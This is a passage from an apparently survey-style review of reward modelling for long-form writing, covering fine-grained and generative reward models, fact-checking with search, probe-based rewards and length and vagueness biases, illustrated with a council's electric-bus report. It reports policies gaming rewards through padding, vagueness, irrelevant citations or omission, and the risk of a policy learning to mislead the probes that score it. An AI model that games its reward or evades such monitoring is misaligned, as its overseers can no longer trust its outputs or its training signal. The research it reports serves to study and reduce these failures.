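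A recent version of the design, *LexReward* (2026), scores Chinese legal answers on three qualities. Its labels come from rubrics instead of people's direct choices. The researchers score several answers to each question against a rubric for each quality, then turn the scores into pairs, because rubrics often give the same score to answers of different quality and a model trained on the pairs can learn finer distinctions. They train three reward models from the same starting point, then combine the changes that training made to each into a single model that scores all three qualities.

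### Scores for sentences and passages

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) scored different qualities and different parts of the text separately. They trained a model to answer ambiguous factual questions using supplied passages. The reference answers averaged about 65 words, far shorter than a report, though they called the answers long-form.

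Annotators marked errors in one answer per question instead of choosing between answers. They highlighted irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent phrases and false or unverifiable statements, and noted any missing information. This took about six minutes per question, roughly as long as comparing four answers in pairs. Two annotators often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a phrase or sentence contained one.

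The researchers trained three reward models on about 2,800 annotated examples:

- **Relevance:** a classifier gives each part of a sentence +1 if it finds no error and −1 if it does.
- **Factuality:** a second classifier does the same for each whole sentence, with the source passages as additional input.
- **Completeness:** a Bradley–Terry model gives the whole answer one score, trained on pairs in which one answer lacks less information than the other.

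During reinforcement learning, the policy received each reward at the end of the phrase, sentence or answer it applied to, with a weight of 0.3 for phrases, 0.5 for sentences and 0.3 for whole answers. In a bus report, the policy would lose 0.5 points at the end of the sentence containing the false range and earn 0.5 at the end of each correct sentence around it. Ordinary GRPO gives all these sentences the same advantage.

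Wu and colleagues compared this policy with one trained on an ordinary reward model, fitted to the same workers' overall preferences. Human judges found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant or repetitive text in the fine-grained policy's answers. They judged its answers more complete in 19.5% of 200 cases, less complete in 9.5%, and equally complete in the rest. The policy trained on overall preferences produced more irrelevant and repetitive text than the model it started from, but fewer factual errors.

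The difference in overall quality was smaller. Judges preferred the fine-grained policy's answers in 30.5% of cases and the other policy's in 24.5%. With 200 cases, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

The reward models differed more clearly, with the completeness model picking the right answer in 70.9% of its pairs and the overall preference model in 57.2%. Wu and colleagues take this as support for their view that overall judgements of long answers are more ambiguous than judgements of a single fault. The pairs and labels also differed between the two models, so some of the gap may come from the data.

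The results also depended heavily on the weights. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers almost 50% longer, and the reward models rated a larger share of sentences as factually correct but a smaller share of phrases as relevant. Removing the relevance model made answers about three-quarters longer and led the policy to copy large amounts of text from the passages. This fits how the rewards add up, since each correct sentence earns points and, without a penalty for irrelevance, the policy gains by adding more of them.

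CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, also had people mark passages but used no reward model. Annotators compared pairs of long answers, highlighted what they liked and disliked, and gave reasons. This took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for a simple choice. The language model that wrote the answers then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each new version was paired with the previous one and labelled as preferred. The two texts in a pair differ in only one passage, so there is no uncertainty about which passage the preference is based on. But nobody checked that each rewrite was better, and the researchers acknowledge that some intermediate versions may be worse.

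They trained one policy directly on these pairs and another on ordinary choices, then had people compare their answers. They report Elo ratings, which use the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. The first policy's 169-point lead implies that people would prefer its answers about 73% of the time, with a wide 95% interval of 51% to 81%.

Marking passages takes extra work, and most existing datasets have only one label per pair, so other researchers try to learn local scores from whole-text labels. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) splits each text into short segments, starting a new one wherever the next token is hard to predict. Its reward model scores every segment, and the Bradley–Terry loss uses the average of these scores as the score of the text.

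Averaging works well when the better text is better throughout, which is what Yin and colleagues saw in their data. It works less well when a long report contains a single serious error. If 149 sentences score 1 and the sentence with the false range scores −5, the average falls only from 1 to 0.96. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) learns how much weight each sentence should get, so in principle one sentence could count for more. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) first spreads the reward fairly evenly over sentences, so that no important sentence loses its share, and then concentrates it on the most important tokens within each sentence.

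A scalar reward model could output a score after every token, though standard training uses only the last score. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested the earlier scores by cutting both texts in a pair at the halfway point. Standard reward models picked the preferred text 48–60% of the time, close to guessing. He then added two terms to the loss, one that pulls every earlier score towards the final score and one that keeps neighbouring scores close together. Accuracy at the halfway point rose to 58–89%, depending on the base model, while accuracy on complete texts barely changed. The labels in his dataset come from both people and AI.

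The sequence of scores can then show where a text goes wrong. When an answer listing the Fibonacci sequence gave 10 instead of 8, the score dropped sharply at that number and partly recovered as the list continued correctly. But each score is a forecast of the final score, so a drop in the middle of a bus report might mean that the reward model detected an error, or only that reports with such a passage tend to get low final scores.

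### Reward models that reason before choosing

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write. It reads the request and both texts, writes a critique of each, and then names the better one. In the critiques, it can check the range in one report against the cited test or list what each report omits.

Developers now mainly train such models by reinforcement learning, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026). The model writes several critiques of the same pair and receives a reward for each one whose verdict matches the label. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a model can often be right for a bad reason. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare models' critiques with those that human annotators had written for the HelpSteer3 data. Even for strong models, 20–30% of correct verdicts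 came with a flawed critique. Some of these critiques contained errors, and others focused on minor points and missed the main fault.

Their solution is to give the model an additional reward when its verdict is correct and its critique makes the same main points as the annotator's. This improved accuracy over training on verdicts alone. Because few datasets include human critiques, they also trained a second model to predict the additional reward for data without them. They use a language model to judge whether two critiques match, and it agreed with human labels on 86% of the 49 critiques they checked, which is a small sample. The method may also penalise a critique that identifies a real fault the annotator missed.

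A pairwise verdict is also awkward to use in GRPO, which needs a number for each text. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 reports takes 120 critiques, whereas a scalar reward model needs only 16 short computations. Asking the generative model to grade each report separately takes less computation than comparing every pair, but it often gives several texts the same grade, as Huang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Long-form RewardBench*. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines scalar and generative models to make judging more efficient.

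### Technical limits on long texts

Reward models are often trained with a maximum input length. *CRISP* sets it at 2,048 tokens, which is enough for short answers. A 3,000-word bus report has about 4,000 tokens, so cutting it to fit would remove almost half. The annotator would have read the whole report, and may have rejected it because its recommendation contradicts its costs. If the recommendation and the costs are both in the missing half, training will still link the rejection to something in the part that remains.

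Even when the whole report fits in the model's input, a scalar reward model computes its score from the hidden state at the last token. An error in the second section can affect the score only if that hidden state still reflects it thousands of tokens later. Huang and colleagues inserted false or harmful statements at different points in AI-written texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. At every length, the scalar model they tested detected errors more reliably near the end. They suggest that the model learned to focus on the later part of its input because the request comes first and is the same for both texts in a comparison. That would explain why the model pays little attention to the request, but not why it misses errors near the beginning of the answer.

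The generative model in the same test, GPT-4o, did worse on longer texts and missed more errors in the middle of a text. Generative models that compare texts also need a longer input, since two bus reports come to 8,000 tokens before any source material. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found that, on a test labelled by automatic metrics, several generative models did no better than chance once the source material passed about 4,000 tokens. Some models stopped following the required answer format, and some gave verdicts that contradicted their own explanations.

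The texts in training pairs are also usually much shorter than a report, including those in HelpSteer3-Preference and LitBench. To test whether this matters, Huang and colleagues sorted 30,000 AI-labelled pairs into four groups by length and trained reward models on each. Scalar models did about equally well on long texts whichever group they were trained on, while generative models did better after training on longer texts. AI judges labelled the training and test data in similar ways, so the result may not hold for human preferences, which could change with length. For example, a reader who enjoys a lively opening in a 300-word answer may care more about finding the costs quickly in a 3,000-word report.

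Longer training examples still need reliable labels. Tang and colleagues find the passages of a long source that matter for a judgement and have a strong model judge the answers using only those passages. The reward model then trains on the full source with that label. This works when a few passages settle the question, such as one about the range of an electric bus. It would be harder to use for judging a report's structure, which depends on how all the sections fit together.

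## Factuality

A reward model can learn to penalise false claims only if annotators notice them, because otherwise the annotators' choices do not depend on whether a claim is true. The model must then detect false claims in new texts, which it can do only if it has learned the relevant facts or can look them up. A sentence that gives an electric bus a range of 400 km looks no different from one that gives the correct range of 250 km. Layout is much easier to learn, because anyone can see whether a report puts its costs in a table, and tables look much the same whatever the subject.

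### When annotators miss an error

Suppose report A has the better layout but makes one false claim, while report B is plainer and accurate. Annotators who notice the claim choose B. The rest choose A 70% of the time because of its layout. If a share n of annotators notice, then

P(A preferred) = 0.7 × (1 − n)

and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the score gap that best fits these choices.

| Annotators who notice | Choices for A | A's score minus B's |
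|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | +0.85 |
| 10% | 63% | +0.53 |
| 30% | 49% | −0.04 |
| 50% | 35% | −0.62 |
| 80% | 14% | −1.82 |

If 10% of annotators notice the false claim, the reward model learns to score the false report 0.53 points higher than the other. That advantage disappears only when about 29% notice, because the effects of the layout and the false claim then roughly cancel out.

Adding pairs of accurate reports that differ only in layout to the training data can reduce this problem. From these pairs, the reward model can learn that the better layout is worth 0.85 points. It can then attribute the remaining difference to the false claim, as a penalty of 0.32 points when 10% of raters notice it. A policy would then gain from correcting the claim, but it would gain more than twice as much from improving the layout.

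Using more annotators per pair would make the problem worse. If 10% of annotators notice the false claim in A, a single annotator prefers A 63% of the time, but the majority of three prefers it 69% of the time, because most annotators miss the same claim.

People do better than this on short texts. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write two answers, most about five sentences long, to each of 100 questions. They then planted one to three errors in one answer by changing details such as names, numbers or dates. Three people judged each pair. When they did not declare a tie, they chose the answer without planted errors 76.83% of the time.

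Ties made up 18% of the judgements, so about 63% of all judgements were right and 19% were wrong. If people who missed the errors were equally likely to choose either answer, 19% of all judgements were right by luck, which leaves about 44% in which the person noticed an error. This is well above the 29% in the example, but a 3,000-word report has about 150 sentences, thirty times as many as these answers.

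### Confident wording and irrelevant citations

The chance of noticing an error also depends on how the text is written. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowd workers to check AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers for several kinds of error. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority, and checked a sample of the texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out texts in which the model refused to answer.

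| Hidden instruction | Texts with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Write with authority | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did in ordinary texts, and about a tenth as often in confident ones. These ratios only roughly estimate how many people notice an error, because the researchers checked fewer texts and each crowd figure combines several people's answers. Annotators who only have to pick the better text would probably check less than these workers, who were told to look for factual errors and to use Wikipedia or Google.

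A reader's overall impression of a text can also affect how accurate they judge it to be. When Hosking and colleagues showed workers a text that answered a different request, the workers marked it as less factual, even though an off-topic statement can still be true.

In one experiment, one group rated the overall quality of responses and another marked their errors. Refusing to answer lowered the quality ratings most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. The people rating quality may have missed the errors, or noticed them and not cared much. Either way, a reward model trained on such ratings would learn only a weak penalty for false claims.

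Texts that sounded more assertive tended to receive higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2, which Meta trained on a lot of human preference data, also sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that training on preferences makes models more assertive, because the models differed in other ways too.

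Citations should make errors easier to notice, but only if readers open them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots with web search. For roughly 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. In a Bradley–Terry model of the votes that included features of the answers, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly (coefficient 0.273) as citations that supported their claims (0.285).

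Irrelevant citations correlated with winning almost as strongly as useful ones. The study does not show that the citations caused people to vote for an answer, because answers with many citations may also have been more detailed. Still, these votes would provide little signal for training a reward model to distinguish a bus report that cites the range test from one that links to the manufacturer's home page.

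### What reward models detect

Detecting factual errors would be difficult for a reward model even if its training labels were perfect. A pair of texts that differ only in the stated range of an electric bus can teach it to reject 400 km for that bus, but not to detect a false figure in a report on heat pumps. A general habit, such as penalising vague sourcing, is more likely to carry over to other subjects. Beyond such habits, the reward model has to rely on facts that the underlying language model learned before reward training.

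*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models prefer accurate answers, using 475 requests from chatbot users. Each request has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, and a reward model passes if it ranks the accurate answer first. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Language models wrote the answers and were sometimes instructed to include subtle errors. Two language models then separately judged each answer's accuracy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which both agreed.

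| Model | Type | Requests passed |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, 72 billion parameters | Generative | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | Scalar | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 82.7% |
| Malik and colleagues' model, 70 billion | Scalar | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 75.5% |
| Malik and colleagues' model, 8 billion | Scalar | 74.3% |
| Original Skywork-Reward, 8 billion | Scalar | 69.9% |

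How much a model knows probably explains part of these differences. Of the two models that Malik and colleagues trained, the larger scored seven points higher, as one would expect if larger models know more facts. Training matters as well. The newer Skywork model beat the original by almost 15 points, although both build on a Llama 3.1 model of the same size. The newer model learned from the 26 million pairs described earlier, and people had verified a small part of these with the help of search.

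Across 113 reward models, the factuality score predicted average results in best-of-n sampling better than any other part of the benchmark. But the tasks were mostly mathematics, programming and short questions, so the relationship may be weaker for reports. The factuality labels can also be wrong, because a false answer counts as accurate if both judging models rate it as accurate.

In longer texts, a reward model also has to find the error. Huang and colleagues isolate this problem with a planted-error test. Gemini 2.5 answered 100 requests at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers then inserted a false statement into one copy of each answer and a similar but true statement at the same point in another copy. Both copies contain an insertion, so a reward model cannot succeed just by noticing that something interrupts the text.

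The test uses one insertion point for every 1,000 tokens, or 36 points per request across the eight lengths. Its total of 7,200 pairs is consistent with one pair per point for each of two kinds of insertion, false statements and harmful ones.

The scalar model, an older Skywork model, was best at catching errors late in a text, while GPT-4o was weaker at catching errors in the middle of a text and in longer texts. The scalar model could therefore miss an invented charging cost early in a bus report, and GPT-4o could miss one halfway through. GPT-4o had written the false statements itself, so ignorance of the facts is probably not the main reason it missed them. These results come from only one model of each type, and newer models may do better.

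### Searching for evidence

One remedy is to let annotators check facts. In the experiment described earlier, human labels improved a reward model much more when annotators could use search and language models. Another remedy is to give the reward model a search tool, so that it does not have to rely only on facts learned in training.

In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a generative reward model that can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature while it compares two texts. It reads the results, then either searches again or gives a verdict. For each of the 27,000 training pairs, a language model wrote a question based on a document and answered it twice, once with the document and once without. The answer written with the document was treated as the preferred text, so no people labelled the pairs. The answers average about 580 tokens, much longer than those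 in earlier datasets for reward models that use tools.

Training had to teach the model when to search. The model received a reward for a correct verdict and a smaller one for choosing the right search tool. When Hu and colleagues removed the search-tool reward, the model largely stopped searching and guessed. When they gave that reward regardless of the verdict, the model searched far too much. Giving the reward only after a correct verdict avoided both problems.

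On 2,000 new pairs made in the same way, the seven-billion-parameter version agreed with the labels 91% of the time. A reasoning reward model of similar size, trained on the same pairs without search, reached 68%. Giving existing models search helped less, raising GPT-4o from 54% to 63% and Claude Opus 4.1 from 58% to 63%.

The 91% probably overstates the ability to detect false claims. The labels record which answer was written with access to the document, and nobody checked that this answer was always more accurate. DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed with 33% of the medical labels, below the 50% expected from guessing. Either answers written without the document often looked better, or the document often did not help.

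Some rejected answers can also be recognized from their wording. One published example begins with a statement that the provided information does not cover the topic. The model trained without search could have used such clues too, so they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. But search may sometimes retrieve the document on which the preferred answer was based, which would make these pairs easier to judge than two reports from the open web.

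On RewardBench, an older and broader test, OpenReward scored 77.7%, slightly below the 78.5% of a model trained on 420,000 pairs without search. Searching also does not guarantee a verdict based on facts. In a published comparison of two answers about Romanian culture, a reward model without search preferred the answer with a numbered list. OpenReward searched Wikipedia and chose the other answer, which matched the label, but it did so mainly because that answer was more detailed, and it did not identify a false claim in either one.

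Searching also takes time and money, especially in reinforcement learning. The training run described at the start has 6,400 groups of 16 reports. With 120 verdicts per group and two searches per verdict, it would need about 1.5 million searches.

### Checking claim by claim

A judge choosing between two reports may still ignore most of their claims. Claim-checking systems check each claim separately. In the system that Findeis and colleagues tested, a language model splits each text into single facts and rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone. It then runs web searches, by default up to three per fact, to decide whether each fact is supported, and compares the two texts using all these results.

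Claim-checking with search raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the pairs with planted errors from 63% to 81% when the prompt was a simple instruction to choose the better text. With a more detailed prompt, which included an instruction to write its own answer before judging, GPT-4o reached 78% without search and 80% with claim-checking. A better prompt alone could therefore provide most of the improvement, at least for short answers to questions that GPT-4o could answer from memory.

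Checking claims one by one mattered more than access to the web. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a search tool without telling it to check claims this way, accuracy did not noticeably improve. The full procedure can also make the system favor accuracy when another quality matters more. On some harmful requests, it checked the facts in both responses and chose the more accurate one when it should have chosen the refusal.

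The number of checks grows quickly with a report's length. If a 150-sentence bus report contains two facts per sentence and each fact takes three searches, checking the whole report takes 900 searches.

Reward models can also learn from human labels to check individual sentences. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used questions from users of Tencent's search engine, together with answers and supporting documents. One annotator marked whether each sentence in an answer matched the documents. A second used web searches and reference works to decide whether the sentence was true, and wrote a short reason.

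A sentence can match its source and still be false, for example when a bus report copies a misprint from the range test it cites. Nakano and colleagues made checking easier by having their model quote its references, but annotators who check only the quotation would approve the false sentence, and a reward for agreeing with sources would then reinforce it.

The best reward model that Ma and colleagues trained first assesses whether a sentence matches the documents, then reasons about whether it is true. It reached an F1 score of 0.34 on false sentences, compared with 0.26 for a model trained on one score for the whole answer. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are false with the share of false sentences that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. If the two shares are equal, a score of 0.34 means that about two-thirds of the flags are wrong and about two-thirds of the false sentences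 go unflagged.

False sentences are hard to detect partly because they are rare. If a checker catches 90% of false sentences and wrongly flags 5% of true ones, then in a 150-sentence report with one false sentence, it would flag seven or eight true sentences on average, and usually the false one too. A reward based on the number of flags would mostly reflect the checker's mistakes.

The rarity of errors also affects how such a checker learns. About 87% of the answers in this dataset were correct, so a checker can score well by approving almost everything. When reinforcement learning used ordinary rewards for correct judgements, the checker got worse at finding false sentences. It improved only when Ma and colleagues added a bonus for catching them and a penalty for missing them.

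### Why accuracy alone favours short answers

Even a perfect fact-checker would be incomplete as a reward, because it penalises false claims but not omissions. For example, a report on a council's buses that correctly says the council owns 40 diesel buses, and nothing else, would receive no penalty despite being useless.

The incentive to write less is strongest when one unsupported sentence removes the whole reward. If each sentence independently has a 97% chance of being supported, a ten-sentence report is free of errors 74% of the time, but a 150-sentence report only 1% of the time. Rewarding the share of supported sentences would penalize long reports less, but the policy could still raise its score by leaving out anything uncertain.

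Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained two small language models with different combinations of rewards. The accuracy reward was 1 if the supplied documents supported every sentence, or if general knowledge did when there were no documents, and 0 otherwise. For coverage, language models wrote a rubric for each question, listing the points a good answer must or could include. Two of the language models that helped make the rubrics also judged the results. The results shown here are for the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

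| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage score, out of 1 | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 21% | 0.46 | 16 |
| Accuracy only | 41% | 0.33 | 12 |
| Accuracy, amount of supported detail, and relevance | 31% | 0.42 | 20 |
| Accuracy, rubric coverage and relevance | 27% | 0.50 | 25 |
| Rubric coverage only | 10% | 0.55 | 36 |

Training on accuracy alone almost doubled the share of answers with no unsupported sentences, but the answers became shorter and covered less of what the question needed. Length and coverage fell more in the other model, an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with answers dropping from 19 factual sentences to 9 and the coverage score from 0.36 to 0.16. In early runs, its answers shortened sharply within a few training steps.

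The third reward in the table adapts an earlier claim-checking design. It adds a small bonus for the number of supported sentences and another for beating the original model's answer in a comparison. This restored the length of the Qwen model's answers but not their coverage, because any supported sentence earned the bonus. A report on buses, for example, could earn it by listing every vehicle's dimensions while omitting the cost of charging equipment.

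Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect, producing answers with more information and far more unsupported claims. The combination that Wang and colleagues favour gives accuracy a weight of 0.5, rubric coverage 0.4 and relevance 0.1. An answer with one unsupported sentence can therefore still earn up to half the reward. This combination improved accuracy and coverage over the starting point in both models.

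Accuracy improved only modestly, and 73% of the Qwen model's answers still contained at least one unsupported sentence after training with the combined reward. One of the four tests behind this average required recalling facts from memory, and almost no answers passed it under any reward, because none of the rewards supplied the missing knowledge. The coverage scores may also overstate the coverage a reader would find, because the evaluation used the same kind of rubric as the reward.

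Training on accuracy alone also affected creative writing, where factuality hardly matters. An LLM judge compared the Qwen model's creative writing with a fixed set of competing texts, and the model's win rate fell from 21% before this training to 11% after it. Training with the combined reward instead raised the win rate to 29%.

### Rewards from a model's internal activity

Searching during training requires many queries because the policy keeps producing new claims. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of these searches with probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. That activity can contain information about whether a claim is likely to be true, even if the model cannot express that information in words.

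The probes were trained on long factual answers written by Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the claims in these answers and checked them with web search. One probe was trained to locate claims, and another to predict which were false. When the second probe flags a claim, the policy keeps, withdraws or corrects it. Two more probes, trained on Gemini's judgements, score the withdrawals and corrections, and the reward comes from these scores.

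The complete system reduced false claims by 58%, according to Gemini. Of this, 35 points came from inserting corrections while the answer was still in progress, which made the text that followed more accurate. Another 13 came from directly fixing or withdrawing claims, and only 10 from the trained policy writing more accurately by itself. The full result also depends on generating 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and choosing the best.

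Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,064.

The policy made about as many claims after training as before. Its answers contained 63.4 claims on average without inserted corrections, compared with 63.6 before training, probably because the reward applied to how the policy handled claims it had already made, so leaving claims out brought no reward. Gemini chose the trained policy's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons, which suggests that the rest of the writing also changed little.

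A policy trained against a probe may learn to produce activity that misleads the probe. To prevent this, the researchers ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. They found no sign that the policy had learned to evade the probes, but caution that it might with longer training.

The system also detected only 56% of the false claims in its final test, and about 15% of the claims it flagged were not false. Some errors may be impossible for any probe to detect. If Gemma learned the wrong range for a particular bus from its original training data, its internal activity may show no sign of uncertainty, and only checking an outside source would reveal the mistake.

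## Coverage and length

Readers notice missing material more easily than a false claim, as long as they expect the material to be there. If a council's request says to include the cost of charging equipment, an annotator can quickly see that one report has a section on it and the other does not. Neither the annotator nor a reward model needs outside knowledge for this, because both can compare each report with the request. Reward models can therefore learn this part of coverage from pairwise judgements.

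Coverage is harder to judge when the request does not list what the report should include. The council's original request, for example, does not mention charging equipment. An annotator who doubts a false range can check it because the report states it, but one who has never bought a bus may not notice that the cost of charging equipment is missing. The other report in the pair may expose the gap by including that cost, but the comparison does not help if both reports omit it.

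Annotators who cannot judge completeness directly may use length instead, since fuller reports are usually longer. According to Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, raters often find complex answers hard to evaluate and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. They argue that a single score also represents length more easily than conciseness. A reward model can detect length without the knowledge of a report's subject that it would need to assess completeness.

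### Length in early preference training

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the apparent progress from preference training came from longer outputs. They trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets using PPO, a reinforcement learning method.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer text preferred | Average length before and after training | Reward gain not explained by length |
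|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 55.7% | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | Users' votes | 59.6% | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% |
| RLCD | AI, prompted to write a good and a bad answer | 63.1% | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% |

The figures in the last column come from comparing rewards before and after training within length bins 20 tokens wide. The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the figure was 15%.

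Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, LLM judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers trained on the real reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. Length alone cannot explain these results, even if the judges favoured it. The WebGPT policy trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens, while the longest of eight drafts from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to write more descriptively to reach the target.

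Annotators preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, which corresponds to a score gap of only 0.23 in the Bradley–Terry model. Yet among answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The researchers followed individual pairs through training and found that most score gaps stayed near zero. In most pairs with large gaps, the model gave the longer text the higher score, and the same was true of most pairs it got confidently wrong. A weak preference for length can decide most rankings when a reward model learns little else from its labels.

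Developers have since tried to remove this bias and have sometimes overcorrected, so its direction now depends on the reward model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems with known solutions. A language model wrote a correct answer of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184, and an expanded version of the correct one of about 477. An older reward model, built on DeBERTa, chose the correct answer over the incorrect one much more often when the correct answer was expanded. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was expanded, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long right one.

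### Changing one feature at a time

Longer texts usually also differ from shorter ones in content, so a correlation between length and reward cannot show whether a reward model responds to length itself. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by rewriting answers to change one feature at a time. They studied length, structure (in practice, list formatting), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness.

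GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question and then rewrote it to add the feature, for example by making it longer and changing nothing else. It then rewrote that version to remove the feature. Rewriting can introduce other changes, such as smoother wording, so the researchers set the original aside and compared the two rewritten versions.

For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided the label. Crowd workers judged four of the features. The researchers judged vagueness, because those questions were about language-technology research and required expertise. The researchers then compared these labels with the choices of four reward models, all trained on an earlier Skywork dataset, and three LLM judges.

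The reward models scored the lengthened answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. People usually preferred the shorter text when the added words carried no new content.

When two answers differed in jargon, the reward models chose the more technical one 47.5% of the time and people chose it 20.9% of the time. The models and people disagreed on more than half of these pairs, so choosing at random would have matched people's choices at least as often. The models and people also disagreed on more than half of the pairs that differed in vagueness. The models chose the vague answer in about 61% of those pairs, much more often than people did.

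Structure gave the opposite result. The models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed on only 12.6%. For sycophancy, the reward models chose the more agreeable answer slightly less often than people did but disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs, so similar overall rates don't imply agreement on individual pairs. The LLM judges chose the agreeable answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

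On average across the five features, people slightly disliked texts with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12 with being chosen), while a reward model favoured them (+0.36). The training data may partly explain this difference. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs where only one text was structured as a list, the list was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a slight imbalance that training may have amplified.

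The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the features. Some of this disagreement is probably due to noise in the human labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement among annotators by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, after removing ties. Agreement was 71.9% for length, which implies that only about 16% of those pairs had a unanimous vote. Three other annotators might have reversed many of these labels. Agreement was 85.7% for vagueness, or about 57% unanimous, so the labels behind the finding that reward models favour vague answers are more reliable.

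### Vagueness as false coverage

The vagueness result matters most for coverage. To make an answer vague, GPT-4o had to mention a wider range of aspects without giving enough detail about any of them. To reverse this, it chose the most relevant aspect and explained it in depth, keeping the answer roughly the same length.

One published example compares two answers to a question about how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. One answer is specific and explains how language models such as BERT changed the work. The other is vague, with a phrase each on objectives, data, methods, evaluation, applications, challenges and future directions. Most of the human judges preferred the specific answer, but the reward model preferred the vague one. A report advising a council on electric buses could earn the same undeserved credit with headings for charging, range, maintenance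 and finance, each followed by a sentence saying that costs vary and need careful planning. A reward model that checks for topics would find all four, even though the report would give the council no figures.

The rewriting changed more than vagueness. The vague answer in this example is also a labelled list, a format that reward models score higher regardless of content. The specific answers also focus on one aspect, so a reader who wanted an overview could reasonably prefer the broader version.

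All of these results come from short texts. The questions on length, structure and jargon were single sentences from a chatbot-comparison site, and a reader could read both answers in a few minutes. Annotators can easily spot padding in two paragraphs, but they may skim a 3,000-word report and credit it for looking thorough. Human judgements of long reports could then favour length more than the judgements of these short texts did, and training a reward model on them would strengthen its bias.

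If a request sets a length and every draft runs to about 3,000 words, length can hardly distinguish the drafts, so the policy has to raise its score in other ways. It could mention many topics without explaining them, which takes few words. Vagueness may therefore be a greater risk than padding in reports of a fixed length.

### Texts with a known order of completeness

Developers can produce texts whose completeness they already know, instead of asking people which text is more complete. Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Coarse to Fine* by removing requirements from writing tasks. They took requests from chatbot users and added five specific requirements to each, covering content, style, format and length. A request about buses, for example, might require two statistics, a discussion of one counterargument, three paragraphs, a formal tone and a closing question.

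DeepSeek-R1 then wrote five texts per request. The prompt for the first included all five requirements, and for the others the researchers removed one, two, three or four at random. A text usually fails to meet a requirement that was left out of its prompt, so the texts with fewer requirements removed are expected to rank higher. This test, called WEval, measures how closely a reward model's ranking matches that order, with a score of 100 for a perfect correlation.

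| Judge | Rank correlation | All five texts in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama, 8 billion parameters | 75.4 | 32.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 8 billion | 82.5 | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, as an LLM judge | 85.4 | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion, as an LLM judge | 93.6 | 78.7% |
| Ren and colleagues' reward model, 7 billion | 94.6 | 78.0% |
| People | 95.7 | 79.4% |

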